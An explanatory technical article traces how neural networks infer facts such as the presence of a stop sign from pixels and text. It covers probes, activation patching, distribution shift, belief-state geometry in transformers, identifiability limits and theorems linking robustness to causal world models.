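# How AI systems infer facts about the world from pixels and text, and how those inferences fail when inputs change

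## How a model gets from pixels or words to a fact

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that infers facts about the world from raw data, such as a photograph or a page of text. Most systems that do this today are neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between. The multipliers, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The network receives only brightness values from a camera or characters from a document, so any output about a road or a patient is an inference from those.

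Researchers have studied for decades what can be inferred from an image. Most methods for examining a network's internal numbers to find out which facts they reflect are about ten years old. This section traces how a model infers a simple fact, that there is a stop sign at a road junction, first from a photograph and then from a sentence.

### From pixels and words to activations

A colour photograph of the junction, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Many vision models process it with a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, named the Vision Transformer. The first step cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, with patches of side $P$, gives

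$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches, so patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 of them, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The cut takes no account of what the picture shows. If the sign straddles four patches, none of them contains an octagon; one has a red corner and some sky, another has half of the lettering.

The network then multiplies each patch's numbers by a matrix of trained weights to produce one vector per patch, and adds a second trained vector that marks the patch's position. Without the position vectors, the network would have no record of which patch lay above which. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches from examples. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them.

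A stack of layers now processes the 197 vectors. Each layer has two parts. In the first, attention, every position receives a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. The second part, a small network that the literature calls an MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their result to what was there before. Leaving out a normalising step, layer $\ell$ computes

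$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(z'_\ell).$$

After a few layers, the vector at the red-corner position can reflect the letters and the pole in neighbouring patches. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. The smallest model in the 2020 paper has 12 layers and produces 2,364 unlabelled activations of 768 numbers each for a single photograph. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the class token's activation into a score for each possible answer, including "stop sign".

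A model processes the sentence "The driver braked at the stop sign" in nearly the same way as an image. A fixed procedure splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table supplies a trained vector for each. Layers of attention and MLPs then process these vectors. In a language model, the activation at the last token yields a probability for every possible next token (Andreas, 2024, *Language Models as World Models*). One difference from image processing is that attention in most current language models runs only backwards. The activation at "stop" therefore cannot depend on the word "sign" that follows it, and the two words can first combine at the position of "sign". A vision-language model handles both images and text. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a language model receives them along with its tokens and answers in text.

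### Many scenes, one image

Physics determines how a scene produces an image, and the network has to infer the scene from the image. *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, a 1988 review by Bertero, Poggio and Torre, calls this inverse optics. Vision problems often don't meet the review's standard for a well-posed problem, which comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard and requires that a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data.

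Uniqueness is the condition whose failure is easiest to see. A sign 75 centimetres wide at 30 metres has the same outline in the image as a half-size replica at 15 metres. In the linear case, Bertero and colleagues write the image as $g = Lu$, where $u$ is the scene and $L$ is the process of image formation. If $Lv = 0$ for some component $v$, then $L(u+v) = Lu$, so the scenes with and without $v$ produce identical images. They call such components "invisible objects". Occlusion is not linear, but a stop sign hidden behind a parked lorry is invisible in the same sense.

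Continuity fails in a less obvious way. The edge of the octagon is where brightness changes steeply, so finding it depends on the slope of the brightness profile. Adding a ripple $\varepsilon \sin \Omega x$ to that profile, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\Omega = 1000$, changes the brightness by at most 0.001 but the slope by as much as 1. So noise too faint to notice in the picture can cause a large error in the estimate.

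What makes an answer possible at all is some restriction on the scenes under consideration. One common way to express it is Bayes' theorem, which *Perception and Reality* sets out as the most popular statistical account of vision:

$$P(\text{sign} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{sign})\,P(\text{sign})}{P(\text{image})}.$$

Some invented figures illustrate how the prior, $P(\text{sign})$, contributes. Suppose a small red blur appears in 60% of frames with a stop sign and 2% of frames without one, and that 20% of frames from town streets contain a stop sign. A town-street frame with the blur then has an 88% chance of containing a stop sign. To the extent that a neural network has such a prior, it comes from the training examples and isn't written in by hand.

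Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, disputes the standard argument. He follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that natural environments obey regularities that make certain patterns of stimulation specific to certain facts. For instance, gravity keeps objects on the ground, so an object's height relative to the horizon is informative about its real size. A sign on a pole at the roadside may then be far less ambiguous than the replica example suggests. Warren expects critics to reply that such constraints are just priors under another name. For a trained network, the dispute makes little difference, because on either account the inference is only as reliable as the regularity behind it and can fail where that regularity doesn't hold.

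Text also poses an inverse problem. Andreas treats it as a problem with hidden variables. The world passes through a series of states, the writer describes parts of them, and the reader has only the description. The sentence about the driver fits a junction with one stop sign or four, by day or by night. A world state is the full set of facts that hold at a given moment. Because the words rarely determine it, a reader can at most infer a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the world states that remain possible. Some facts also follow from a text without appearing in it. After "Workers replaced the stop sign with traffic lights", the sign is gone, although the text doesn't state this. Andreas suggests that tracking such changes may be the only really reliable way to predict text. This is a reason to look for world states inside language models, but it doesn't guarantee that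 we will find them.

### Reading a fact and changing it

A linear probe is the simplest instrument for looking. A researcher runs the network on photographs with and without stop signs, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{sign}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

comes out near 1 for photographs with a sign and near 0 for the rest. Photographs that played no part in the fitting then give the probe's accuracy. The network's own weights stay as they were. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who gave the method its name, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Their version handles several classes at once by replacing $\sigma$ with the softmax function, $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which turns a list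 of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Later layers are worth probing because they can put information about the scene into a form that a simple calculation can use. As Alain and Bengio acknowledge, they cannot add to the information already in the pixels, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. The image file contains the information needed to detect the stop sign, but no weighted sum of raw pixel values is likely to detect it wherever it stands in the frame. The probe should also be simple, because a deep network used as a probe might compute the fact itself. A linear probe, Andreas argues, can do little more than translate what is already there, though even its accuracy needs comparison with baselines before it means much.

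If a pattern in the activations varies with the presence of the sign, the network represents the sign in a weak sense, but its output may not depend on that pattern. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that the main limitation of probing is that it doesn't show whether the network uses a property to make its predictions. Because the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, the probe's success shows only that the activations correlate with the property.

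Testing whether a network uses the information in an activation takes a causal intervention, which means changing activations on purpose and watching the output. The most common form is activation patching, which is unrelated to image patches. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test how a network recognises a stop sign, a researcher can use two photographs of the same junction, one with the sign and one with it edited out. The researcher runs the network on the photograph with the sign and saves its activations, then runs it on the other photograph, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one before the remaining layers run. If the output moves towards "stop sign", the copied activation carried something that the later layers act on. The test locates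 activations related to whatever differs between the photographs, so a pair that differed only in daylight would locate the ones that deal with lighting.

Copying in this direction tests whether an activation is enough to produce the answer, while copying from the photograph without the sign into the run on the photograph with it tests whether the answer needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ. Suppose one part of the network responds to the octagonal shape and another to the letters, and either is enough for the answer. Disabling the part that responds to the shape then changes nothing, which could be misread as showing that the network ignores the shape. If the answer requires both parts, restoring only one does nothing, and that part could be wrongly dismissed as irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind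 of inputs tested.

Instead of using a second photograph, a researcher can push the activation along the direction that a probe has found, from $h$ to $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This can create an activation that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens even when every number comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies about $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Sometimes this is harmless because the later layers ignore the difference. In other cases the unnatural activation triggers pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the output may change as the researcher predicted,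 but for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works.

### Four questions about an inference

With these tools, "does the model recognise stop signs?" splits into four questions that can have different answers.

1. Does the input settle the fact? With the sign behind a lorry it does not, and no network can make up for that. A second camera might.
2. Can a probe read the fact from the activations? The sign may be in plain view and still leave no readable trace, for instance because training never rewarded the network for keeping one.
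3. Does the model use it? A probe may find the sign at every layer while the output depends on something else.
4. Does the inference survive a change of inputs? The network may have relied on a shortcut, such as the white line across the road, which goes with stop signs in the training photographs without being what makes them stop signs.

### What can change between training and use

Probability notation makes the last question more exact. Let $x$ be the input and let $y$ be 1 if the scene contains a real stop sign and 0 if not. Training examples come from one joint distribution of $x$ and $y$, and the examples that the network meets later may come from another. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift, for which distribution shift is now the commoner name, as any difference between the two:

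$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x, y).$$

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distribution $P(x,y)$ can be written as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and each textbook kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

Fog is a typical example of covariate shift, in which $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Grey, flat images that were rare in training become common. Any particular grey image is as likely to contain a sign as before, so the right answer for each image stays the same, but the network was trained on few of them. Thick fog also hides the sign, so the image no longer shows whether one is there. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would not call this covariate shift, because they reserve the term for problems in which $x$ determines $y$,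 as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. A stop sign causes its image, as a disease causes symptoms, so on their view fog changes $P(x \mid y)$, the way signs look, which they classify as concept shift. Later work on vision is usually less strict. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night as a case of covariate shift.

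Stop signs are rare on motorways, so $P(y)$ changes there while $P(x \mid y)$, the appearance of scenes with and without a sign, stays roughly the same. This is called label shift or prior probability shift. The right answer for a given image still changes, because a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ fixed also changes $P(y \mid x)$, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out. The red blur from before made a sign 88% likely when one frame in five contained one, but it makes a sign only 3% likely when one frame in a thousand does. A network that still outputs 88% is then badly overconfident.

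Now suppose an advertiser prints the red octagon on posters. A close crop of an octagon used to mean a stop sign nearly every time, and now it sometimes means a poster. This is concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$ itself. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates it the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It matters how much of the scene $x$ includes, though, because a wider crop that shows the poster's edge may still be enough to tell the two apart. The textbook definition also holds $P(x)$ fixed, but real posters would change it by adding octagons to the street. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called cases where both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change impossible to solve.

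All of these definitions assume that $P(y \mid x)$ had some value in training for every input that turns up later. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this value is arbitrary for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where it places any probability. Suppose the authorities adopt a stop sign with an entirely new shape and colour. Two networks can agree on every image the old source could ever supply and give opposite answers on the new sign, and more data from that source would not favour either. There is then no answer to whether the relation between image and sign has changed for the new design. Chen and Xia handle this by comparing new inputs mainly with nearby training inputs, and their error bound assumes that the network's output cannot change too sharply between neighbours. The redesigned stop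 sign keeps its old meaning, but a sign for a rule that did not exist at training time belongs to a class the network has never had. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this case semantic shift. Every answer the network gives for such a sign is wrong unless the list of possible answers includes something like "other".

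## What theory says can be recovered

Mathematical theory covers much of what a learner could in principle infer from inputs that the training source could supply. A good predictor of a sequence must track certain hidden facts about the sequence's source, but no amount of data can determine some other facts. Ordinary training satisfies some of the assumptions behind these proofs much better than others.

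### Tracking a hidden state

The simplest setting is a hidden Markov model, a machine with a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds in row $i$ and column $j$ the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer who knows these matrices and whose belief state is the row vector $\eta$ should respond to token $x$ by changing the belief to

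$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability the observer assigned to $x$ before seeing it. The rule is Bayes' theorem applied one token at a time.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what they emit. The observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. $S_0$ cannot have emitted it. $S_1$ always emits 1 and then moves to $S_R$, so it contributes 1/3 to the weight on $S_R$. $S_R$ emits 1 half of the time and then moves to $S_0$, so it contributes 1/6 to the weight on $S_0$. Dividing both weights by their total, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 in $S_R$ and 1/3 in $S_0$. The other rows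 of the table follow in the same way.

| Tokens seen | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer gives the next token 50/50 odds, as at the start, but holds a different belief. If the next token is 0, the observer knows that a 1 will follow, whereas an observer who had seen only a single 0 would give 1 a probability of 2/3. A predictor that merged the two beliefs because their forecasts agree would make less accurate predictions later.

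This reasoning amounts to a theorem for recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step. To predict as well as possible, such a network must keep in its summary everything about the past that bears on the whole future. A transformer, by contrast, can use attention to reread all the earlier tokens at every step, so it could discard a distinction and compute it again when needed. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

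Researchers trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. A linear regression from the final layer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states reproduced the fractal. The regression still worked when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

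In Mess3, the next-token forecast determines the belief, so a network that represented only the forecast would also have passed the test. Results from a second process remove that doubt. Random-random-XOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ, and many of its 36 belief states share a forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for nearly all the variation ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and distances between next-token forecasts for much less (0.31). The belief states could be read only from the activations of all layers joined together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. That makes sense, since the last activation only has to produce the next token, and it means that a probe that finds nothing in one layer doesn't show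 that the network lacks the information. It also fits the finding that some models trained on game records merge positions that allow the same next moves.

The experiment used at most five hidden states and three tokens, and it didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs. The theory doesn't require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves random-random-XOR perfectly without one.

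### How attention approximates the update, and what happens in larger models

The update rule computes each belief from the one before, while attention processes all earlier tokens at once and sums their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) derived the best such sum in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. It starts from the belief with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, computed as if that token were the only one seen. In the 0, 1, random example, after 1 and then 0, this gives 2/3 on $S_0$, 2/3 on $S_1$ and −1/3 on $S_R$, which isn't a probability distribution. The correct belief is 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so a later step has to fix the sum.

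Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum but differed from the true belief geometry. The MLP then transformed it into something close to the true geometry. The attention weights depended almost entirely on how far back a token was. With the settings in their main example, the predicted weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back.

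Large language models are not deliberately trained on such processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters with 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models, written as strings of the letters F, Q and V. The language models had to work out both the process and its current state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted after that point recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very badly. Patching and steering activations within the directions the probes found left predictions about as good as before, but moving the activations to the point for an unrelated belief made predictions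 much worse.

The beliefs could be read from the models' activations, and the models used them, though not fully. For most families of processes, the models forecast only about as well as a predictor that remembers the last three to five tokens, and a readout trained on the activations usually did better than the model's own output. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the result is little evidence of how often models form and use such beliefs by default.

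It is harder to verify what a model has inferred from ordinary text, because nobody knows the true hidden states behind the text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle to confirming that a geometric pattern in a language model is a belief state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids the problem by using a hidden variable with eight values to steer the generation of text. A model trained on that text carried a noisier version of the optimal observer's belief. A control model that had not learned from the steered text guessed the variable's current value better than chance but did not track the belief, so a probe that tests only for the most likely state could easily mislead.

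### Worlds made of parts

A belief about everything at once soon becomes too large to store. If the world consists of $N$ independent parts with three states each, a joint belief needs $3^N - 1$ numbers, and separate beliefs about each part need only $2N$. Keeping them separate loses nothing so long as, once the token is known, the state of each part evolves without regard to the others. Formally, each token's matrix must be a product of one matrix per part:

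$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five small processes side by side and encoded each combination of outputs as a single number from 0 to 431, so the data did not mark which processes the outputs came from. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions and separate beliefs in 10. The network had 120 dimensions. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, and after training 11 were enough. By the same measure, the theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles. A larger network with 480 dimensions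 behaved similarly.

The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five parts, so tracking them separately loses information. Surprisingly, the networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and where the noise was heavy they used more dimensions only later. With 20% of the tokens replaced, they stayed near the separate form throughout. A partly trained network may therefore treat connected things as independent. Unlike the random-random-XOR experiment, this one cannot show that the network represents information about outputs beyond the next token, because each part's belief and its next-output forecast determine each other.

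### What observations leave open

In all these experiments the researchers knew the hidden states and could look for them. A learner that has only the observations faces an ambiguity that more data doesn't remove. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign depends on two independent factors, the distance $z_1$ and the amount of daylight $z_2$, each on a scale that gives it a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

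$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}.$$

It depends only on how far the point $(z_1, z_2)$ lies from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. The blends

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are therefore also independent and standard normal. If a camera turns the factors into an image by $x = g(z_1, z_2)$, a different camera function applied to $u_1$ and $u_2$ yields the same images with the same frequencies. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell whether distance and daylight are the separate factors or the two blends are.

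The problem is easy to see with normal distributions but doesn't depend on them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, showed that independent factors are not unique if the mixing can be non-linear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for methods that try to learn one separate number per factor. The proof stretches each factor into a normal distribution, rotates them, and stretches them back, which gives a second description of the same data. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a representation that separates the factors of one description must mix those of the other, because changing any one factor in the first changes every factor in the second.

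Both descriptions contain the distance, and a probe trained with distance labels will find it in either, so the theorem does not imply that the facts are lost. It leaves open which quantities vary separately in the world, and that matters when only one of them changes. Nightfall changes only $z_2$, but a system that relies on the blends $u_1$ and $u_2$ would register a change in both.

Extra data can show which factors are the true ones. Two photographs of the same sign, one taken at noon and one at dusk, differ only in daylight, and labels for even one factor help in a similar way. Without such data, the learner needs assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that these must concern both the model, so that it prefers particular solutions, and the data, so that the preferred solutions are the true ones. One such assumption is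 that the factors are not normally distributed. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The new coordinates, which are blends of the original factors, are therefore not independent, and the learner can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) applies this principle by searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates most independent.

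ICA by itself handles only linear mixing, but cameras do not combine factors linearly. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove that ICA can still recover the factors approximately, up to their order and sign, under three further conditions. The process that generates the data must roughly preserve distances, so that similar factors give similar images, the network's decoder must do the same, and the network must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. They tested the method on four image collections with known factors, using a score for how far each learned number reflects only one factor. The average score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, but on the only collection of real photographs it rose just from 0.42 to 0.44. They also used the true factors to choose among their trained networks, which would be impossible without labels.

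Nelson and colleagues distinguish this kind of recovery from consistency between training runs. A linear map could align the activations of two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M with an average error of 13% of the space's diameter. This agreement shows only that training keeps arriving at similar answers, which could all be the same wrong blend. It doesn't show that models converge on the real structure of the world, as is sometimes inferred. The hidden Markov experiments have a similar limit, because infinitely many machines can generate the same token sequences. The sequences determine the probability of every possible future, and the belief geometry is canonical only in that sense.

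### Meaning from text alone

A learner with only text sees words only in relation to other words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that this is never enough to learn meaning. In one of their thought experiments, a learner has to master a programming language from source code without ever running it. Critics replied that code contains assertions, such as a line stating that `x` equals 3, and that programmers mostly write assertions that are true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a perfect learner could learn from these assertions.

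Their learner has the very generous advantage that it can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. It must then represent each expression so that a second program, without the oracle, can decide whether any two expressions are equal in any given context.

If every expression in a language has the same value wherever it is valid, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle identifies one as equal to the given expression. It then uses that string's position in the list as the representation, so "2+6" and "8" get the same number. The search always ends because the list includes the given expression itself. The learner can now identify which expressions have the same value, but the procedure doesn't connect any of them to things in the world, such as eight apples.

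The method fails when a language has variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-based languages that differ in the value of a constant `M`, which may be infinite. A function `leq()` returns whether `n` is less than `M`, and each program sets its own `n`. If `M` is infinite, the oracle always reports that `leq()` equals `True`. The learner must stop at some point, so there is a largest `n` it has queried, say 1,000. It would have received the same answers if `M` were 1,001, so it builds the same representation in both languages. But at `n` = 1,001 the function returns `True` in the first language and `False` in the second, so no learner can be right for the whole family.

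Real text gives a learner far less information than an oracle does, so the impossibility result also applies to a learner that has only text. But the result concerns being exactly right in every context. A learner that had seen `leq()` at every `n` up to 1,000 would be right about all of those values, which is enough understanding for most purposes. The formal model also assumes that the surrounding text determines what an expression refers to, whereas in English, what "the dog" refers to depends on which dog is in the room. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder. Letting the learner run code is of limited help, because it can still try only finitely many values of `n`.

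The distinction between the two kinds of language shows up in actual training. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models similar to GPT-2 and RoBERTa, trained only on expressions from a context-independent logic language, could compare and evaluate those expressions consistently. When the researchers made the language context-dependent and changed nothing else, performance dropped substantially.

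### A bound on error in a new domain

A learner that has recovered enough about one source of data may still fail on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, limit how badly. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source, where training took place, and on the target, where it is in use. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could have produced. Then

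$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D + \lambda.$$

Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. $D$, usually written $\frac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target error rates of $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for which that sum is smallest.

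The proof takes three steps. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $D$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If $h$ has a source error of 2%, $D$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 1%, its target error is at most 8%.

Unlabelled photographs from the target domain are enough to estimate $D$, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labels. If posters of stop signs appear and the crop is too tight to show their edges, no classifier does well on both domains, so $\lambda$ rises, but the rise can't be detected from the images alone. $D$ can also be large for modern networks, which are flexible enough that $\mathcal{H}$ may contain two classifiers that agree on nearly all daytime images and disagree on nearly all night-time ones. $D$ is then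 close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The network may still work well at night, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Methods that correct for a shift usually work from a model's representation of its inputs, which adds another weakness. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a shift may involve things outside the text, such as who wrote it, or details in the text that the representation has dropped. They show that the resulting error in the estimated loss is at most

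$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

From the data, users can estimate $\sigma$, which measures how poorly the representation predicts the loss, and $\nu$, which grows as source and target overlap less. They have to guess plausible ranges for the other three quantities, which describe how much the missing variables would explain. The derivation also assumes that every text that can occur in the target had some chance of occurring in the source, which excludes anything completely new.

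### When robustness requires a causal model

A bound on error cannot be used to determine what a system must know to keep its error low. Engineers have long suspected that good control requires a model of the thing controlled. Richens and Everitt (2024) observe in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, often cited as proof of this, establishes only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing would meet that condition.

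"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves a theorem about an agent that makes a decision in an environment of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The environment can shift through local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as forcing a sign to be present, and through random mixtures of these interventions. If the agent's regret stays below $\delta$ under all such shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, so they shrink to zero as it does. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities.

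An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent approaches a junction that it cannot see. Braking earns 1 point if there is a stop sign and loses 1 if there is none. A sign is there 20% of the time, so braking is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the agent drives on. Then someone installs a sign with probability $p$ and tells the agent $p$. Braking is now worth $p - 0.6(1-p)$, which passes zero at $p = 0.375$. An onlooker who knows the rewards and sees the agent switch to braking at that point can calculate the original 20%. Richens and Everitt's proof applies such tests to each variable in turn, and also recovers the direction of cause and effect.

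Ordinary supervised training generally can't recover that direction from data alone. A stop sign causes its image, so removing the sign changes the image, but painting over the image leaves the sign in place. Labelled photographs give the joint distribution of images and signs, which is generally just as compatible with images causing signs. No training method can therefore guarantee low regret under every shift from those photographs without further assumptions or data from changed conditions. The theorem is often quoted as evidence that capable systems have causal models, but it is equally evidence of this limit on classifiers trained on a fixed dataset.

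Some of the theorem's other premises fit practice better than others. One is that the agent knows which shift has taken place. Deployed systems usually don't, but adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so the conclusion still applies. Another is that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. This holds for a system that labels images but not for a self-driving car, whose braking changes what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. The most demanding premise is that the agent has low regret under shifts in all the relevant variables, including hidden ones. Training usually minimises average error on one collection of data, perhaps with some images cropped or darkened, and nobody has shown that any large model achieves low regret under all these shifts. Robustness to fewer shifts would presumably require only part of the causal model.

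### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states, all visible to it and all reachable, and its actions lead from state to state with fixed probabilities. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

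$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of incompatible goals, and its choices reveal its estimates because a competent agent favours the goal it is more likely to achieve. For a transition that happens half of the time, an agent that handles goals of 51 steps with a $\delta$ of 0.1 must have an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability. With goals of 501 steps, the estimate must be within about 0.03. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the 51-step bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard with almost no information about the probability of rare events, which may be the events that matter in a car or a hospital.

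The theorem has an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct such a myopic agent whose behaviour is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so an observer can't infer that probability from its choices. Language models begin their training on a task that looks similar, predicting the next token, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model from that training. But the exception doesn't show that they lack one, because it concerns what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices between actions, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. The hidden Markov experiments also found beliefs about the further future inside networks trained to predict the next token. The theorem bears more directly on models that have had further training on long tasks.

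Even there, the guarantee may not apply. No one has tested such a model on every goal in the required family, and the guarantee is empty if the model fails completely on even one. An experiment suggests that such failures matter less than the theory implies. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents failed completely on some goals, yet a version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

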